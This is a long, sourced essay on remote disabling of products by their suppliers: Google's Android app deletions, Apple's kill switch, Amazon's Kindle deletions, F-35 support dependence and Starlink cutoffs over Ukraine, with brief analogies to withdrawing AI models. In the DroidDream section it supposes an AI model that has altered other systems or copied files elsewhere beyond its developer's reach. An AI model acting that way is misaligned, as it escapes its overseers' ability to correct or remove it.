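Google disclosed that it could delete apps from customers' phones before it did so. The first Android phone appeared in October 2008, and MacRumors' *Google Also Includes Kill Switch for Apps in Android* (2008) quotes the terms of Android Market, Google's app store. If an app broke Google's agreement with developers, the company could remove it from customers' phones "at its sole discretion". Those terms cover much more than malware, since an app can break the agreement without harming anyone. A Google spokesperson gave a narrower account in ABC News' *Why Android's 'Kill Switch' Is a Good Thing* (2008), saying that the company might uninstall apps in limited cases of "malicious intent".

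The security researcher Jon Oberheide (2010) explained in *Remote Kill and Install on Google Android* that the command travelled over an encrypted connection that every Android phone kept open to Google's servers, over wifi or the mobile network. The phone sent short messages at intervals to keep the connection alive, and reopened it after switching networks.

Google also used this open connection for ordinary installations. When an owner tapped "Install" in the Market, Google's servers sent the phone an INSTALL_ASSET instruction over the connection, and the phone then downloaded and installed the app. To delete an app, Google sent a REMOVE_ASSET instruction the same way, and the Market software on the phone carried it out.

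Google could therefore install software on a phone without any action by the owner. Oberheide approved of remote removal but was more worried about remote installation. An attacker who intercepted one phone's connection might forge an instruction to install a malicious app, and one who broke into Google's servers could do the same to many phones.

Google first used the removal command in June 2010, on two of Oberheide's own apps. One, RootStrap, periodically contacted a server and ran whatever code it found there. The other was the same program disguised as a preview of a *Twilight* film, and about 200 people downloaded it in the first 24 hours. Oberheide wanted to show how an attacker could spread an innocent-looking app, wait for someone to discover a new flaw in Android, and exploit it on all those phones before mobile carriers sent out a fix. None of the code he supplied was malicious.

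After Forbes covered his work, Google asked him to withdraw the apps from the Market, and he agreed. Later that day his own phone notified him that Google had removed them. Rich Cannings, Google's head of Android security, wrote in *Exercising Our Remote Application Removal Feature* (2010) that the removal would "complete the cleanup". He said the apps had misrepresented their purpose but were not designed for malicious use and had no access to private data, and that most users had already uninstalled them. He cited the Market's terms of service as authority for the removal. Google's first use of remote removal therefore went beyond the "malicious intent" that its spokesperson had described two years earlier.

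### The malware removal of March 2011

The second use was a real emergency. On the evening of 1 March 2011, Google learned that apps in the Android Market contained malware, which security companies called DroidDream. Some of the apps were pirated versions of legitimate ones. Google removed them from the Market within minutes. On 5 March, *An Update on Android Market Security* (Cannings, 2011) announced that Google was also deleting the apps from customers' phones.

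Press figures vary because the count kept rising. Engadget's *Google flips Android kill switch, destroys a batch of malicious apps (update)* (2011) gives an early estimate of 21 apps and 50,000 downloads. Wilcox's *Google removes Android malware so you don't have to* (2011) gives 58 apps. In LinuxInsider's *Google Remote-Detonates Dirty Apps, Promises to Do Better* (2011), a Google spokesperson said about 260,000 people had downloaded the malware. It is unknown how many of their phones were infected, because the malware did nothing until the owner opened the app.

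Once opened, DroidDream broke through the barrier separating Android apps from one another and from the system. It then installed a second program as part of the system, where the owner could neither see nor remove it without special permission. Deleting the original app would leave that second program behind. Randy Abrams of the security company ESET told LinuxInsider that the kill switch could not undo other things the malware had done. Deletion generally has this weakness, which would also apply to an AI model that had already altered other systems or copied files elsewhere.

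Google also installed a program, the Android Market Security Tool March 2011, that reversed the changes on affected phones. The deletion was effective because Google could also install software remotely, the power that worried Oberheide. A supplier that had given up that power to reassure customers, and kept only the power to delete, could have helped them much less that week.

Google could clean infected phones without the carriers' cooperation, unlike Samsung, which had to wait for Verizon to distribute its update to the Galaxy Note 7. But Google could not protect those phones on its own from other apps that used the same flaw as DroidDream. The flaw was in Android itself. Google had fixed it in version 2.2.2, and most phones still ran older versions. Weintraub (2011), in *Google to throw the kill switch on malicious apps*, blamed carriers and manufacturers, who had little incentive to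 update a phone after selling it. Cannings could say only that Google was working with its partners on a fix.

Google's response was slower than the first few minutes suggest. According to LinuxInsider, a developer had been trying to alert Google for more than a week. A commenter on Cannings's post partly defended Google, saying that the early warnings were complaints about pirated apps and that Google acted at once when somebody reported the security problem through the proper address. Even so, four days passed between the removal from the Market and the announcement of the deletions, which Abrams thought gave the malware plenty of time to steal information.

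### The switch Apple seems never to have used on an App Store app

Jonathan Zdziarski, a security researcher, discovered Apple's unannounced kill switch in August 2008 while examining an iPhone 3G. MacRumors' *Apple's Ability to Deactivate Malicious App Store Apps* (2008) reports that he found a configuration file containing the address of a list of "unauthorized" apps on Apple's servers. He inferred that the phone checked the list from time to time to determine which apps to turn off. The list then contained only what looked like a test entry.

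Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, confirmed within days that the switch existed. He said he hoped never to use it, but "we would be irresponsible not to have a lever like that to pull". Techdirt's *Is The iPhone App Kill Switch Really Such A Surprise?* (2008) instead attributed the switch to Jobs's wish for full control. According to ITPro's *iPhone has hidden 'kill switch'*, Zdziarski thought it might be a defence against malware or a way to disable apps that interfered with Apple's business.

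Accounts differ on what Apple's kill switch would do. According to Fortune's *Steve Jobs 60 million iPhone apps downloaded* (2008), Apple could remove a malicious app. iDrop News' *Can Apple Delete TikTok and Other Apps From Your iPhone?* suggests that the app and its data would stay on the phone but the app would no longer run. In that case Apple could reverse a mistake without having to restore anything, which matters to anyone with work stored in the app.

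iDrop News has found no case in which Apple used the switch on an app from its App Store. A rumour in 2010 that the company had deleted a navigation app, NDrive, from people's phones turned out to be false. 9to5Mac found that several readers still had it, and the app's makers confirmed that Apple had not pulled it from phones.

Apple has disabled apps that never went through the App Store. It lets businesses distribute internal apps to their employees under a certificate, a credential that the iPhone checks before running the app. Some companies, including Facebook and Google, used these certificates to get around the App Store's rules. When Apple revokes a certificate, every app issued under it stops working, including any that broke no rule. This method is cruder than the list Zdziarski found, but Apple has shown that it can stop software already on customers' phones.

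### Taking a product off the shelf

News reports often confuse deletion with delisting, in which a store stops offering an app or book but leaves existing copies alone. Apple has removed thousands of apps from its Chinese store under government pressure, and iDrop News reports that Apple disabled none of the copies already on phones. Amazon likewise lets customers keep reading books they bought before the titles were delisted.

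In 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration officers, from its store. Tsai's *Lessons From San Bernardino and ICEBlock* calls Apple's control over distribution a kill switch and argues that its existence is a bigger problem than this one use of it. Delisting does not stop installed copies from working, so the case shows that Apple will stop distributing an app under political pressure but is only weak evidence that it would delete one from customers' devices. Google's deletions from customers' devices in 2010 and 2011 remain much better documented than anything recent, such as the unexplained Kindle reports of 2025.

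Delisting still harms existing users eventually. iPhone apps get their updates through the App Store, so a delisted app gradually becomes less usable. iDrop News expected this to happen to TikTok under an American ban. Someone who loses their phone may also be unable to reinstall the app. The AI equivalent of delisting is removing an open model from a download site. People who already have the weights can keep running them, and can also share them, which an iPhone owner cannot easily do with an app.

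### Why customers sued Amazon and not Google

Amazon was sued and Google apparently was not, but their customers' reactions differed less than that suggests. eWeek's *Amazon Settles Kindle Suit, but Will Other Issues Follow?* (2009) found that users of Amazon's own Kindle forum largely accepted Bezos's apology, and that the device was still selling well. In around ten of the 50 or so comments under Cannings's 2011 post, Google's users object to the company's power over their phones, and one asks what would happen if somebody hijacked the system and declared every app invalid. Many more comments are about how the malware got into the Market or why phones went without updates. People who comment on a company's blog are not a fair sample of its customers, but there is little sign of wider anger.

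| | Kindle books, July 2009 | Research apps, June 2010 | DroidDream, March 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed in advance | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reason given | First "a problem", later lack of rights | Apps misrepresented their purpose | Malware |
| Notice | Emails, with the reason about a day late | Message on the phone | Emails and messages on the phone |
| Customers' own work | Notes became useless | No loss reported | No loss reported |
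| Who benefited most | Rights holder and Amazon | Unclear | Phone owners |
| Reaction | Press criticism and a lawsuit | Little reported | Mixed comments, no known lawsuit |

**Prior disclosure** clearly mattered legally. The plaintiffs could quote a licence that promised a permanent copy, whereas Google's terms expressly allowed removal. Disclosure probably had less effect on how people felt, because few had read the terms. In 2011 one commenter asked whether Google could really remove something without permission, and another told him to read the fine print. Comparing Apple with Google provides a rough test. Apple's undisclosed switch caused a fuss in 2008 although it had deleted nothing, and Google's disclosed switch also caused one when journalists noticed the clause two months later. ABC News argued that Google deserved a milder reaction because it had been open, but that doesn't show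 that people reacted more mildly.

The reason given for a deletion seems to have mattered more. Several commenters who disliked Google's power made an exception for malicious code. The plaintiffs in the Kindle case first asked the court to declare that Amazon had no right to delete anything, but they accepted a similar exception in their settlement. The unauthorised edition of *1984* that Amazon deleted was no danger to its readers. Google also deleted Oberheide's apps without much protest, although they were harmless. This is weak evidence that the reason didn't matter, because the apps were free, useless and on very few phones, so hardly anyone had a reason to complain.

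Amazon notified customers of the deletion, and those whose Kindles were offline got the notice before their books were deleted. Its content angered Bruguier, who accused Amazon of deceit for passing off the removal as a technical glitch. Google named the malware problem publicly and told affected users what it was doing to their phones. Neither company asked for consent, which some of Google's critics wanted. Still, Amazon could have avoided part of the anger simply by giving the true reason in its first email.

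The **loss of customers' own work** made Amazon's position worse but was not necessary to the dispute. The loss of Gawronski's notes was the most sympathetic part of the lawsuit, and his lawyers proposed a separate subclass for people in his position. Amazon's offer to restore the notes suggests that it recognized the strength of this complaint. But Bruguier sued without claiming to have lost any notes.

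The reactions may also have depended on **whose interest the deletion served**. Amazon had sold something it had no right to sell, and its correction left customers worse off. Google was also fixing a failure in its own store, but its deletions benefited the phones' owners. This difference fits the reactions well, but its effect can't be separated from that of the reason given, because in both of the large cases the reason determined who benefited. The two factors could be separated if a supplier deleted something useful to its customers in order to protect other people. An AI developer that withdrew a dangerous model from customers who were using it harmlessly would be in that position, and Google's good reception in 2011 is a poor guide to how those customers would react.

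Three deletions by two companies are too few to test five explanations properly, and there are others. Books and apps may differ because readers had paid for *1984* and wanted it, while nobody wanted DroidDream. The irony of deleting *1984*, a novel in which the state destroys inconvenient records, also helped attract journalists. Amazon's earlier deletions provide some evidence for this. According to the complaint, Amazon had reportedly deleted copies of books by J. K. Rowling and Ayn Rand earlier in 2009, and Poynter (2009) notes that it had removed illegal Kindle editions before. Those customers had the same licence as Gawronski and no more disclosure, yet their losses do not seem to have led to a lawsuit or an apology before the Orwell deletions.

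## Disabling by withholding support: the F-35

The F-35 is a stealth fighter built by the American company Lockheed Martin. The Aviationist's *DOT&E Says No Combat-Capable TR-3-Configured F-35s Were Delivered in FY2025* (2026) puts the worldwide fleet at over 1,300. The United States flies more than 800, and allied countries fly the rest. After the Trump administration suspended military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine in March 2025, newspapers in several European countries began asking whether the United States could also remotely ground their countries' F-35s.

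There is no public evidence of a switch that would ground the jet at once. TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* collects the official replies to the rumour that one exists. Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, told a newspaper on 5 March that he had no indication that this was possible, and that the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft. Two days later the Swiss defence ministry said that nobody could block the jets by interfering with their electronics from outside, and that Switzerland needed no one's consent to use its weapons in its own defence. On 8 March, Lockheed Martin emailed journalists about the "rumors" and pointed them to both statements. The F-35 Joint Program Office, the Pentagon body that runs the programme, said more generally that its agreements let every operator fly and maintain its jets effectively.

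These denials are weaker than they look because Lockheed Martin, which knows the software best, relied on two customers who know it much less well. The Aviationist's *The F-35 'Kill Switch'* (2025) puts the software at more than eight million lines of code, and few foreign governments have seen any of it. Still, a hidden switch would be dangerous for the United States too, because an enemy who found it might be able to ground American jets. TWZ, though highly critical of how much allies depend on Washington, found no evidence of a switch either.

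TWZ's main argument is that the United States does not need a kill switch. An F-35 needs spare parts, a connection to a logistics network and current data about enemy defences. The United States controls most of the supply of these and could withhold them without sending the aircraft any command.

### Spare parts and sealed components

F-35 operators draw most of their parts from a shared pool. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, describes a common network of manufacturers, repair depots and warehouses that serves every country in the programme. Two American companies manage support, Lockheed Martin for the aircraft and Pratt & Whitney for the engine. Since 2012 the programme has treated parts as US government property until somebody installs them in a jet, so a country may have spares on its own air base that belong to the United States.

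Repairs depend on the United States too. According to TWZ, many components come sealed because of export controls, especially boxes of critical electronics. Operators have to send faulty ones to a designated facility because nobody in their own country knows how to repair them. Lockheed Martin and Pratt & Whitney have also kept the rights to important technical data. GAO found that even American military maintainers could not repair significant corrosion without a contractor's help because they lacked the data.

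A country that lost this support could fly its jets until something broke. It would then use up its spares and strip parts from some jets to keep others flying. The scarcest part would limit how many jets could fly, because a jet with a cracked canopy (the transparent cover over the cockpit) stays on the ground even if every other spare is in stock. A 2025 study by Lockheed Martin found enough manufacturing capacity for 95% of F-35 parts, but too little for 48. GAO notes that some of those 48, including the canopy, are already among the main reasons jets can't fly.

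Nobody has published an estimate of how long a fleet would last without support. TWZ expects it to become unusable "maybe not instantly, but soon enough", while The Aviationist expects the jets to remain flyable but become much harder to maintain. The best available evidence is how the F-35 performs with full support. In fiscal year 2025, American F-35s could perform at least one of their missions 44% of the time and all of them 25% of the time, down from 67% and 38% in 2021. A shortage of parts contributed to the decline, but so did corrosion and new jets that arrived before their software was ready.

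An older Defense News report, also based on GAO's work, puts the average repair time for a broken part at 141 days, against a target of 60, and the backlog at more than 10,000 parts. With delays like these, the number of jets able to fly would probably begin to fall soon after a cut-off. How soon would depend on the country's own stock of parts, which even the US government might struggle to determine. GAO reports that the Pentagon has no complete record of how many F-35 parts it has bought or where they all are.

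### The logistics network

Squadrons use ALIS, the Autonomic Logistics Information System, to order parts, plan missions, record repairs and track the condition of each aircraft. The Pentagon is replacing ALIS with ODIN, the Operational Data Integrated Network, but *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that the transition was still under way in February 2026.

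Defense News' *Could connectivity failure ground F-35?* (2016) explains how ALIS worked at the time. Each squadron had a server that exchanged data with a national server. The national server stored the country's data and passed it to a single global server, which handled orders for spare parts. A Lockheed Martin executive said that a squadron could work for about 30 days without reaching the national server, storing its data and uploading it when the connection returned.

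Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that the 30 days are a licence check, after which the aircraft would not start. But officials disagreed about what would happen in a longer outage. In 2016, GAO warned that the main servers had no backup and that losing one could take the entire fleet offline. Lieutenant General Christopher Bogdan, then head of the programme office, replied that there was "absolutely" no truth in this. In his office's worst case, squadrons would have to keep maintenance records by hand, as they do for older aircraft.

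General Ellen Pawlikowski, who was in charge of equipment and supply for the US Air Force, compared ALIS to a laptop that works offline but eventually has to send something. She said she could refuel a jet without ALIS, and replace a part if she had the spare, but would have to report the replacement at some point to get another spare.

On her account, the F-35 is fail-open, and the network matters mainly because operators order parts through it. A country that could no longer get parts would lose little more if it were also cut off from the network, apart from help with planning missions. GAO was worried about an accident that would affect every operator, including the Americans. Washington could presumably avoid affecting the others by disconnecting only one country's server.

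The 30-day figure is ten years old, and no comparable figure for ODIN seems to be public. The Aviationist expects ODIN to be less centralised and to process more data on site, which might let a squadron operate on its own for longer. It also notes that neither system connects to the aircraft's flight controls. TWZ says the United States might be able to disrupt a country's jets by sending bad data through the network, but adds that this would breach the contract and might endanger the rest of the fleet.

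### Mission data files

A mission data file contains the information an F-35 needs to recognise and avoid the threats in a region. Ground crews load it through ALIS or ODIN before a flight. Bill Sweetman, an aviation writer quoted in The Aviationist, calls it the jet's "electronic battle manual". The file describes the characteristics of known targets, which the aircraft's computers match with what its sensors detect. The jet can then identify a target while giving off very few signals of its own. The file also contains models of enemy radars, which the system uses to plot the "blue line", the route on which the enemy is least likely to detect the aircraft.

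After a flight, the crew downloads the sensor data, and specialists use it to improve the next file. Most of this work takes place in the United States. The F-35 Partner Support Complex, a US Air Force unit, programs and tests the files for eleven countries, including the United Kingdom, Italy, Norway, the Netherlands and Japan. Those countries pay the whole cost, but American policy forbids them to run independent tests outside the continental United States. US security rules also reserve certain tasks for American citizens.

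Foreign specialists do take part, and by December 2022 the Italian air force had produced its first file for its own F-35s. But Sweetman says that in 2009 Washington refused Britain's request for its own reprogramming laboratory, reasoning that its partners would trust it to act in good faith.

If the United States stopped supplying new files, a country could presumably keep using its old ones, but they would become less accurate as an enemy moved its radars or changed their signals. Sweetman describes updates during a conflict as "rapid and frequent", which suggests that an old file would lose value quickly in a war, though no published figure shows how quickly.

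Withholding mission data would make the jets easier to shoot down but would not reduce the number able to fly. A government that only wanted to intercept stray aircraft over its own territory would therefore lose much less than one planning to attack targets behind Russian air defences. Customers who keep an AI model's weights after its developer stops supporting them would be in a similar position, because the model would still run as before but its knowledge would become outdated.

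General software upgrades matter less in the short term. The Aviationist compares an F-35 without them to a smartphone that still makes calls but gradually stops supporting new apps. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, found that the programme fielded no new combat capability in fiscal year 2025. A country that Washington had cut off from upgrades that year would have missed no new combat capability, though it might have missed some software fixes.

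### What Washington did to Turkey and Ukraine

In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme, mainly because Turkey had bought S-400 air-defence missiles from Russia. TWZ reports that the United States removed Turkey with the support of other partners and blocked the delivery of jets, parts and equipment that Turkey had already paid for. The programme also dropped its Turkish suppliers, some of which had been major subcontractors for years. The ban was still in force in July 2026, when Trump suggested he might lift it (McIntyre, 2026, *Can Turkey finally be trusted with America's premier fighter jet?*).

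Turkey's removal showed that Washington would exclude an ally that had already paid. But because the jets never reached Turkey, it provides no evidence of how fast a working fleet would decline without support. The removal also gave Turkey a reason to continue with its own stealth fighter, the Kaan, which first flew in 2024.

In March 2025, Washington suspended its support for Ukraine, which was fighting a war with American weapons and whose forces had already run into limits on their satellite internet service. Press reports said that Ukraine's F-16s, an older American fighter, had also lost updates for their jamming equipment, which interferes with enemy radar and needs new data when the radars change. The evidence for this loss is much weaker than the evidence for the suspension.

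Wolfgang Ischinger, a former head of the Munich Security Conference, nonetheless treated some restriction on the F-16s as a fact. He told the German newspaper Bild that Germany might consider cancelling its F-35 contract if the United States restricted those jets in the same way. If the reports about the jammers were correct, they describe the closest known parallel to withholding mission data from an F-35. Ukraine's pilots could still have flown, but with increasingly outdated protection.

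A customer can also lose support without any dispute with the supplier. Switzerland has ordered five American Patriot air-defence systems and now expects them four to five years late, because the United States decided to supply Ukraine first. Breaking Defense's *Swiss cutting F-35 order by six, facing up to five year Patriot* (2026) reports that the Swiss government is considering a second system made in Europe.

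### Whether the dependence amounts to a veto

TWZ's editor, Tyler Rogoway, thinks that Washington can "severely hamper" an exported weapon simply by ending support for it, and that the most advanced weapons deteriorate fastest. People who share this view think the United States has an effective veto over how its allies use the F-35. Washington might never need to use it, because an ally would have to consider the loss of support before starting an operation that Washington opposed.

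Such a veto would be much stronger over a long campaign than on the first day of fighting. The Swiss ministry's claim that Switzerland needs no consent to use its jets is therefore consistent with Rogoway's claim that the jets would soon be of little use without American help.

China Military Online's *Purchases of US-made fighter jets highlight Europe's defense autonomy dilemma* (2026) argues that the F-35 has made Europe more dependent on the United States, even though European factories make parts for it. A Chinese military outlet has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the article's list of what remains under American control, including the core source code, the stealth coatings and the engines, largely matches what Western specialists report.

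Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the British defence institute RUSI, accepts that the dependence is real but doubts that it is Europe's main problem. In a war, many European forces would also rely on the United States for targeting, long-range communications, reconnaissance and munitions. A country that needs all of these will not become independent by buying a different fighter. The extreme case is the German F-35s' planned mission of carrying American nuclear bombs, which Bronk considers completely dependent on the United States whatever aircraft is used.

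Bronk's argument is a good reason not to cancel the F-35 in isolation, but it implies that Washington's leverage extends well beyond one aircraft. The argument applies less to a country like Switzerland, which wants fighters mainly to protect its own airspace and would need less American help to do so.

Greg Bagwell, a former Royal Air Force officer, argues that the dependence is partly mutual. His example is the British company BAE Systems, which in 2023 earned 42% of its revenue in the United States and 26% in the United Kingdom. These figures show that British and American industry are closely connected, but they don't clearly support his argument, because a company that earns so much from American customers also gives Washington a way to pressure Britain.

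European-made parts might restrain Washington more, because American jets need them, but European governments would find it hard to use them as leverage. The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be 'Jailbroken'* (2026) explains that manufacturers deliver parts to a shared supply chain, which sends them wherever operators need them. Several governments have resisted calls to stop supplying parts to Israel because the system doesn't let them choose who receives what. A European country that stopped its deliveries would therefore harm every operator, including itself. Turkey also made parts for the jet, but that did not keep it in the programme.

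The damage to American arms sales is probably a stronger restraint. The Aviationist argues that cutting off an ally could ruin the reputation of American weapons abroad, perhaps permanently. It would also weaken Europe's air defences and leave Europe more reliant on American forces, which Washington says it does not want. This restraint works only if Washington cares about future sales and its allies' defences, and European doubts about whether it does had revived the rumour.

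### Israel's exemption, data filters and "jailbreaking"

Israel is the only operator known to have negotiated substantial independence. It can fly its version of the jet, the F-35I, without ALIS or ODIN, install software developed in Israel, and carry out the heaviest maintenance itself. It still needs parts from abroad, although TWZ believes it has additional ways of getting them. The US Air Force names Israel among the countries that pay for its mission data work, so Israel may not be fully independent for mission data either.

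Other countries would find it hard to get the same terms. Britain was the only top-level partner in developing the jet, and BAE Systems wrote some of its source code, but the US government still refused Britain a laboratory.

Some partners have at least limited what the United States learns about them. Insinna (2019), in *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here's why they didn't*, cites Pentagon documents about countries that objected to the data flowing through ALIS, which could show the American military and Lockheed Martin when and where those countries' jets were flying. At least two countries threatened to leave the programme or stop sending data. The programme's head at the time, Vice Admiral Mat Winter, said nobody had ever told him that.

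In August 2018 the Pentagon gave Lockheed Martin a $26 million contract to develop a filter that would let each country control what data it shared, and some partners were using it by mid-2019. The filter protects a country's secrets but cannot replace parts or mission data that stop arriving. Lockheed also developed the filter that is supposed to limit its own access. Still, the threats may have helped the partners get a filter they wanted, and the American side had good reason to fear losing customers and their data.

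In February 2026, Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, said in a podcast that "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone". Jailbreaking a phone means removing the maker's restrictions so the owner can install unapproved software. Tuinman said this was something he should never say, and he gave no details. Trevithick thinks he may have been speaking figuratively or about something the Netherlands could attempt in future. The Aviationist points out that the country is not known to have had direct access to the jet's source code. Nobody outside government can tell whether the claim is true.

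Even a successful jailbreak would solve only part of the problem. Dutch engineers might be able to install their own software, but they would have to understand the aircraft well enough to write it. They would also need a source of intelligence about enemy defences, a way to test new mission data files, and a continued supply of American parts. Trevithick warns that jailbreaking could prompt the United States to cut off that supply, if it had not already done so, and Lockheed Martin to take legal action. A jailbreak would therefore make most sense after a complete break with the United States, when the Netherlands had little support left to lose.

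Tuinman still broadly supported the F-35, arguing that even without updates it would be better than other fighters. This may well be true while the jets can fly, but it doesn't address what happens when parts run out, and the Netherlands has no other fighter.

### What governments bought

The March 2025 alarm did not stop deliveries. The Aviationist counted over 1,100 F-35s in service that month and over 1,300 a year later. Many of the newer jets were ordered before the alarm, so the increase is weak evidence of what buyers would choose now. Switzerland and Canada provide better evidence because both governments have since had to decide whether to continue.

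Switzerland chose the F-35 in 2021 and agreed to buy 36. It now expects to get about 30 because of the price. The government had believed the price was fixed, but learned in 2025 that the jets could cost between 650 million and 1.3 billion francs more. *Switzerland Is Cutting Back on Its Lockheed Martin F-35A Joint Strike Fighter* (Larson, 2026) reports that a parliamentary committee later found the price had never been fixed. Keeping all 36 would have required another 1.1 billion francs. The government instead asked for 394 million, which parliament approved in September 2026 over the left's objections, according to La Télé's *Le Parlement approuve 394 millions supplémentaires pour les F-35* (2026). The first jets should reach Switzerland in 2028.

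The Swiss government also considered leaving the contract but rejected the idea on security grounds. The defence procurement office, armasuisse, explains that the current fighters will reach the end of their service life and that Switzerland could no longer guarantee the security of its airspace from 2032. The government accepted the risk of an American cut-off to avoid a certain gap in its defences.

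Canada signed an agreement to buy 88 F-35s in January 2023. Prime Minister Mark Carney later ordered a review of the purchase amid Trump's trade and annexation threats. The Canadian Press' *Canada receives its first F-35 jets from U.S., as full order remains* (2026) adds that Trump had talked of selling allies jets with limited capabilities so that American aircraft would remain superior. A government worried about this has to consider which capabilities its jets will have on delivery, as well as what Washington might later withhold.

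The review was due to end in 2025. *Canada Signed an Agreement to Buy 88 Lockheed Martin F-35A Fighter Jets* (Buckby, 2026) reported that by October 2026 the review had no deadline and Canada had committed to only 16 of the 88 jets. The air force received its first two that month. On 29 October, the defence minister, David McGuinty, said the full purchase was still under review, according to *Canada still reviewing F-35 purchase after RCAF received its first jets* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

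Canada may end up with a mixed fleet that includes the Gripen, a fighter made by the Swedish company Saab. Pugliese (2026) reports in *If Canada picks the Gripen fighter, these local firms would help Saab* that Saab has offered to build the jet in Canada with several leading Canadian aerospace firms. Building it there would give Canada more control over repairs and parts, though a second type of fighter needs its own training and spares.

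Buyers who want a stealth fighter have few alternatives to the F-35. France, Germany and Spain halted work on the fighter central to their joint air-combat programme in June 2026, and TWZ expects Tempest, the British, Italian and Japanese project, to take years or even decades. Bronk estimates that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35.

Canada has more room to negotiate than most operators because it has not yet committed to 72 of its 88 jets. The Netherlands has already replaced its entire fighter force with F-35s, so its remaining leverage lies mostly in future upgrades and purchases and in the parts its companies make.

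## Cutting off a service the product depends on

A product that needs its supplier's network or servers for every use can stop within seconds, whereas an F-35 that lost American support would decline over weeks or months. A satellite internet terminal, for example, has to join the operator's network before it can carry data. The network identifies the terminal, checks the rules for its account and location, and carries or refuses its traffic. The operator can cut off a customer by changing a record or a rule on its own computers. This is the easiest way to disable a product, because no command has to reach the customer's device.

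The supplier can also cut off only part of a service, such as one account, area or product, or any terminal moving faster than a certain speed, and can restore it by reversing the change. Since 2022, American companies have reportedly done this to an army, the prosecutor of an international court, an intelligence unit and all users of two AI models.

### Starlink over Kherson, 2022

Starlink is a satellite internet service run by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Ukraine asked Musk for it two days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and he announced ten hours later that it was active. Ukrainian troops came to rely on it to talk to their commanders, fly drones and aim artillery.

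That September, as those troops advanced on the occupied city of Kherson, Musk reportedly told a senior engineer to cut coverage there and in other areas Russia had seized. Three people familiar with the order described it to Reuters, in an investigation carried by Insurance Journal (2025), and said staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, and artillery units struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said the outage stopped troops from surrounding a Russian position at Beryslav, though Ukraine later retook the town and Kherson.

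SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify an error. Musk had written a few months earlier that "we would never do such a thing". The three sources believed he feared that Ukraine's advance would provoke a Russian nuclear strike, a fear that some senior American officials shared. A signals specialist near Kherson remembered the outage lasting several hours, while a drone expert in the south remembered it lasting several days.

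Reuters's sources said that coverage had extended to Ukraine's pre-war border until the order came, so they were describing the withdrawal of a working service. Their account conflicts with a more innocent explanation, that SpaceX may have limited coverage in occupied areas to keep Russian forces from using it and the advancing Ukrainians moved beyond the permitted area. The drone expert's recollection that the connection disappeared "when we started to proceed" fits both explanations.

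The Kherson story is better supported than the more famous one about Crimea. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson wrote in 2023 that Musk had switched off coverage in Crimea to stop an attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that Crimea had never had coverage and that he had refused a request to turn it on. Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed.

SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that Starlink "was never intended to be weaponized", according to Fortune (2023). She told reporters that the company could restrict Ukraine's military use of it and had done so, but gave no details.

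Ukraine had little choice but to react mildly in public, because no other network could replace Starlink. During the outage, Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon and got few explanations. Afterwards, Reuters reports, the government worked to charm Musk, and a minister publicly expressed trust in the service that November. Poland bought about half of the more than 50,000 terminals that Ukraine had received by April 2025 and pays their subscriptions, but it could not have kept them connected if SpaceX had decided to cut them off.

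### Shutting out Russian terminals, early 2026

Ukraine later asked SpaceX to use the same power against Russia, whose forces were using commercial Starlink terminals to guide strike drones. DroneXL (2026), citing the Ukrainian defence adviser Serhii Beskrestnov, reported that in January 2026 SpaceX began disconnecting any terminal over Ukraine that moved faster than about 75 to 90 km/h. Osborne, in *SpaceX, Ukraine Unveil Methods To Prevent Russian Drone Starlink Use*, gives the limit as 75 km/h and calls it the first in a series of joint measures.

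SpaceX could see how fast a terminal was moving but not which army had attached it to a drone, so the speed limit also disconnected Ukrainian terminals on fast vehicles or aircraft. Ukraine therefore planned to replace the limit with a registration list. Tech Newsday's *Ukraine says Starlink curbs have slowed Russian drone attacks* quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, as saying that only approved and registered terminals would work in the country. Russian military bloggers warned that their own troops also used Starlink for internet access along parts of the front. The registration scheme later shut out terminals used by Russian forces.

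The list worked better than the speed limit because Ukraine knew which terminals were its own, so SpaceX could refuse all the others without having to locate the Russian ones. A Russian soldier with a stolen or smuggled terminal could not connect it to the network, just as a thief cannot renew a chip's expired licence. But the list also gave SpaceX a more complete record of the terminals Ukraine's army depended on.

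### The speed limit of October 2026

Ukraine's drones also used Starshield, a military service that runs over the Starlink network with a classified, encrypted signal that is harder to jam or hack. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine’s Access to Starshield* (2024) reported that two Pentagon contracts paid for Starshield on 3,000 terminals in Ukraine.

On the night of 13 October 2026, Starshield terminals began losing their connection on fast-moving drones. The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) quotes Beskrestnov, who said that the terminals now worked only up to 100 mph (about 160 km/h), that Ukraine's forces had received no warning, and that the limit had disrupted a number of missions. On 15 October Ukraine's defence ministry announced that service in motion had been restored up to 160 km/h, which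 suggests that the first restriction was stricter. *Starlink limit hits Ukraine’s drones* (Marszałkowski, 2026) mentions unconfirmed reports of links failing at 60 to 70 km/h, which would also have affected many slower reconnaissance drones.

Russia launches the Shahed, a propeller-driven attack drone that flies at roughly 180 km/h, at Ukrainian cities. An interceptor drone has to fly faster than that to catch it, which puts it over the 160 km/h limit. The headline of Stanciuc (2026), *'We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor'*, refers to this problem. The limit also ruled out Starshield on jet-powered drones.

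Commanders reported lost drones. By the end of October, President Volodymyr Zelensky had given his clearest indication yet that the disruption had contributed to civilian deaths, according to PBS News' *Starlink* page. No published count separates those deaths from those that Russian attacks would have caused anyway.

Officials and Musk gave incompatible explanations:

| Date in October | Source | Account |
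|---|---|---|
| By the 16th | White House | A "technical malfunction" |
| 15th | Two US officials and a Western official, to Reuters | The order came from inside the White House and went to the Pentagon |
| 16th | President Trump | He had not ordered it and did not think Musk had |
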